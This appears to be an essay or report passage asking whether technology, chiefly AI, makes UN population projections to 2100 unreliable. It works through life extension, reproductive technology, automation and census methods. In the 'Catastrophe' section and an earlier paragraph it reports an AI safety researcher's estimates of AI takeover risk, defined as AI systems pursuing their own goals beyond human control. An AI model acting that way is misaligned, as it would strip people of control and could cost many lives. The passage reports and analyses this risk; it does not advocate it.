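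The effect of a transformation on the population in 2100 also depends on when it happens. The UN's high scenario assumes half a child more per woman, with almost all of the increase in place from the early 2030s, and this adds 4.2 billion people by 2100. If the same increase began in 2090, it would raise annual births by about 33 million, from a total of roughly 120 million, so it would add only a third of a billion people by 2100.

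### How soon AI might change things

*'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, thinks artificial general intelligence is two to three years away. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. Kanchwala points out that their definitions differ and that agreeing on a number doesn't prove it right.

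Both men run AI companies, but their industry's forecasts have held up fairly well. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Experienced forecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

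Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and OpenAI Foundation board member, sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. Speaking as a private citizen, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. Narayanan says in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", and Singh and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet in *Beyond Superintelligence*. But 2100 is more than seven decades away. According to the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan's comments suggest he expects systems able to replace people in much of their work within the next few decades. If that's right, he and Hassabis disagree mainly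 about speed, and the change could come well before 2100 on either timetable.

Narayanan's view of work is a bigger problem for Alexander. Narayanan expects that "everything will change yet mostly stay the same". Electricity changed almost every job and household, but demographers could still project populations by extending past trends.

### Much longer lives

World life expectancy reached 73.5 years in 2025, up 7.1 years since 2000, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 CPD Study Guide* (2025), a guide for a model UN conference. At that pace, gaining another twenty years would take about seventy years.

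Suppose instead that a treatment appears in year $T$, reaches everyone in the world at once, and delays every later death by $k$ years. The extra people alive in 2100 are those who would otherwise have died in the last $k$ years of the century, or since year $T$ if that is a shorter time:

$$\text{extra people in 2100} = D \times \min(k,\; 2100 - T)$$

Here $D$ is the number of deaths a year without the treatment. In the UN's medium scenario, the population hardly grows or shrinks late in the century, so about 10 billion people living about 80 years implies roughly 125 million deaths a year. Fewer people die each year around mid-century, when the population is younger, so the table uses 120 million. The table leaves birth rates unchanged.

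| Treatment | Reaches everyone by | Extra people in 2100 | World population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays every death by 10 years | 2090 | 1.2 billion | 11.4 billion |
| Delays every death by 20 years | 2080 | 2.4 billion | 12.6 billion |
| Delays every death by 40 years | 2060 | 4.8 billion | 15.0 billion |
| Prevents every death | 2054 | 5.5 billion | 15.7 billion |

A delay of only ten years would take the total to the top of the UN's 95 per cent range. A delay of forty years, giving a life expectancy of about 120, would add slightly more people than the UN's high scenario, which assumes half a child more per woman. But even if nobody died after 2054, the population in 2100 would be only about 50 per cent larger than the UN projects.

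These are upper limits, because no treatment reaches everyone at once. If a treatment delayed death by twenty years for only a fifth of the people who would otherwise have died, it would add about half a billion people to the population.

The UN's mortality model doesn't include any such treatment, and IHME's and IIASA's central projections don't appear to either. Spears and colleagues tried a life expectancy of 120, but only in their projections beyond 2100.

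### Later births and births without pregnancy

So far, reproductive technology has had little effect on world population. *Population, technology and research in the context of sustainable development* (UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, 2026) reports more than 10 million births from assisted reproduction between 1978 and 2018. That is about 0.2 per cent of all births in those years, which numbered well over 5 billion.

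Better and cheaper treatment could raise the share. Gitau Mburu, a scientist at the World Health Organization, estimates that about one in six people experience infertility at some point. In *Infertility research and technology advances*, Mburu (2025) adds that one cycle of IVF can cost up to twice a patient's annual income in some countries. He also warns against equating infertility with falling birth rates, though later motherhood contributes to both.

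If a breakthrough let one woman in twenty have two children she couldn't otherwise have had, the total fertility rate would rise by roughly 0.1. IHME estimates that a difference of that size in low-fertility countries changes the world's population in 2100 by about half a billion.

Technology that let women have children easily in their fifties might first lower the yearly birth rate, because more couples would wait. Some would eventually have children they would not otherwise have had, but others might still wait too long. Longer gaps between generations would also slow any population decline.

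Artificial wombs would undermine the cohort-component method, because it ties births to the number of women of childbearing age. If pregnancy were unnecessary, that limit would disappear, and a country such as South Korea could in principle recover quickly. Somebody would still have to want the children and bring them up, and pregnancy is probably not why most people stop at one child. But a few people who wanted very large families could raise fertility noticeably. If one woman in a hundred had twenty more children than she otherwise would, the average would rise by 0.2 children per woman.

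New contraceptives would instead lower birth rates. Researchers are developing male contraceptives, skin patches with microscopic needles, and injections that women can give themselves, according to UN DESA's *United Nations expert consultation series on population, technology and research* (2025). Contraception is the only reproductive technology that IHME's model includes explicitly. None of the projections compared earlier has a scenario for artificial wombs or for widespread childbearing after 50.

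### The cost of children and the value of work

If machines could look after children safely, parents would save a lot of time and money, and some would probably have larger families. AI might also make mothers' work less valuable, so they would give up less pay by staying at home. But the same loss of income could make couples feel too insecure to have a child. UN DESA warns that AI is more likely to disrupt women's jobs than men's.

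New technology could make projections based on social conditions badly wrong. In Earth4All's simulation, fertility falls as income per person rises, so if automation made everyone rich, the simulation would project very small families. But income lowers fertility partly because richer people have careers that children interrupt, and in an automated economy many people might not have careers. None of the major projections includes a scenario in which AI makes children cheaper to raise or breaks the link between income and family size.

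Automation could also make a correct projection less important. Much of the concern about ageing populations is that there will be too few workers to support the old. Alexander finds it odd to fear both a shortage of workers and mass unemployment caused by machines, and he thinks unemployment is the more likely problem. If he is right, South Korea's population could shrink exactly as projected without the expected strain on pensions, provided the government could tax the wealth that machines produced.

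Michael Herrmann of the UN Population Fund told the UN's expert consultation in 2025 that rich countries with shrinking workforces would have to rely on robotics and AI. In poor countries, where the workforce is still growing, he saw a possible trade-off between investing in technology and creating jobs. A projection of nearly half a billion Nigerians in 2100 could then matter more than it does now, because so many people would be looking for work.

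### Catastrophe

In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth, with people powerless to stop them (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans couldn't keep the environment habitable.

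Even a fairly small risk of this kind would make the UN's 95 per cent interval too narrow. The interval leaves a 2.5 per cent chance of a population below 9.0 billion in 2100, about an eighth below the medium scenario. Suppose that Christiano's 10 per cent for the next year is right and that a third of takeovers would kill at least an eighth of humanity, spread evenly across age groups. That year alone would add a risk of about 3.3 per cent, more than the UN's 2.5 per cent for all causes until 2100. The one third is invented, but anyone who accepts an estimate close to Christiano's can't also accept that the chance of a population below 9.0 billion is only 2.5 per cent.

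The UN, IIASA and IHME all leave an AI catastrophe out of their central projections. The National Research Council's justification for leaving out nuclear war applies here too, since few plans based on the forecast would matter afterwards. That is a reason to calculate what happens if there is no catastrophe, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

### What the UN's work on technology covers

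The UN Population Division held four expert consultations on technology in October 2025, and technology was the theme of the Commission on Population and Development in April 2026. No change to the population projections was announced in the key messages for that session or on the Division's website. The messages describe technology mainly as a way to improve health care, support older people and collect data. Governments at the session couldn't agree on a resolution, according to IPPF's *Statement from the International Sexual and Reproductive Rights Coalition*.

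Technology may improve the starting figures for a projection long before it makes the projection obsolete. UN DESA reports that 35 countries missed the 2020 round of censuses. At the consultations, Andrew Tatem of the University of Southampton described how his group combines satellite images, night-time lights and mobile phone records to estimate how many people live in each 100-metre square. Health workers have used the results for vaccination campaigns in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the UN has to work from very old censuses. Other speakers put the cost of a census compiled from government registers at about $0.10 per person, compared with $7 for a traditional count.

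Nearly all of the projected growth to 2100 is in sub-Saharan Africa, so an invention that changes family life only in rich countries would leave much of the UN's forecast intact. New technology would have far to spread, since the UN's figures show that only 39 per cent of people in the least developed countries use the internet and 15 per cent of the world's people have access to AI. Very capable AI might speed up its own spread, but electricity, clinics and equipment would still take time to build.

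### Is the forecast still worth having?

A projection can be useful even if its conditions will probably not hold. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that technology will make its pension plans irrelevant. A reform that costs 5 billion dollars and would save 100 billion in the other 10 per cent of cases has an expected benefit of 10 billion, so it is still worth making. A pension ministry has to plan for what Alexander calls a "weird sliver of probability space", even if he may reasonably decline to spend his own time on it. Most of the ministry's decisions also concern the next twenty or thirty years, when technology will have had less time to make its plans irrelevant.

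Defenders of projections can add that expecting a transformation doesn't give them a better number. Longer lives would raise the total, a catastrophe would lower it, and cheaper childcare or new contraceptives could move it either way. Someone convinced by Alexander still has no reason to replace 10.2 billion with 8 billion or 14 billion. This is a good reply to anyone who cites AI in support of a rival figure, but it doesn't answer Alexander, who offers none. He declined to join a contest to predict the world of 2050 for the same reason. If he is right, projections need a far wider range, perhaps one too wide to use.

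Others object that hoping AI will solve the problem is not a plan. In an online discussion of falling birth rates, a commenter said that progress in AI would probably make any demographic collapse irrelevant. The campaigners who started the discussion answered that people could say the same about almost any problem, including climate change. Another participant replied that AI is more likely to reduce the need for workers than to fix the climate. This distinction is fair because automation directly addresses a shortage of labour. But a government would still not know who will own the machines or how it will pay pensions if they arrive twenty years late.
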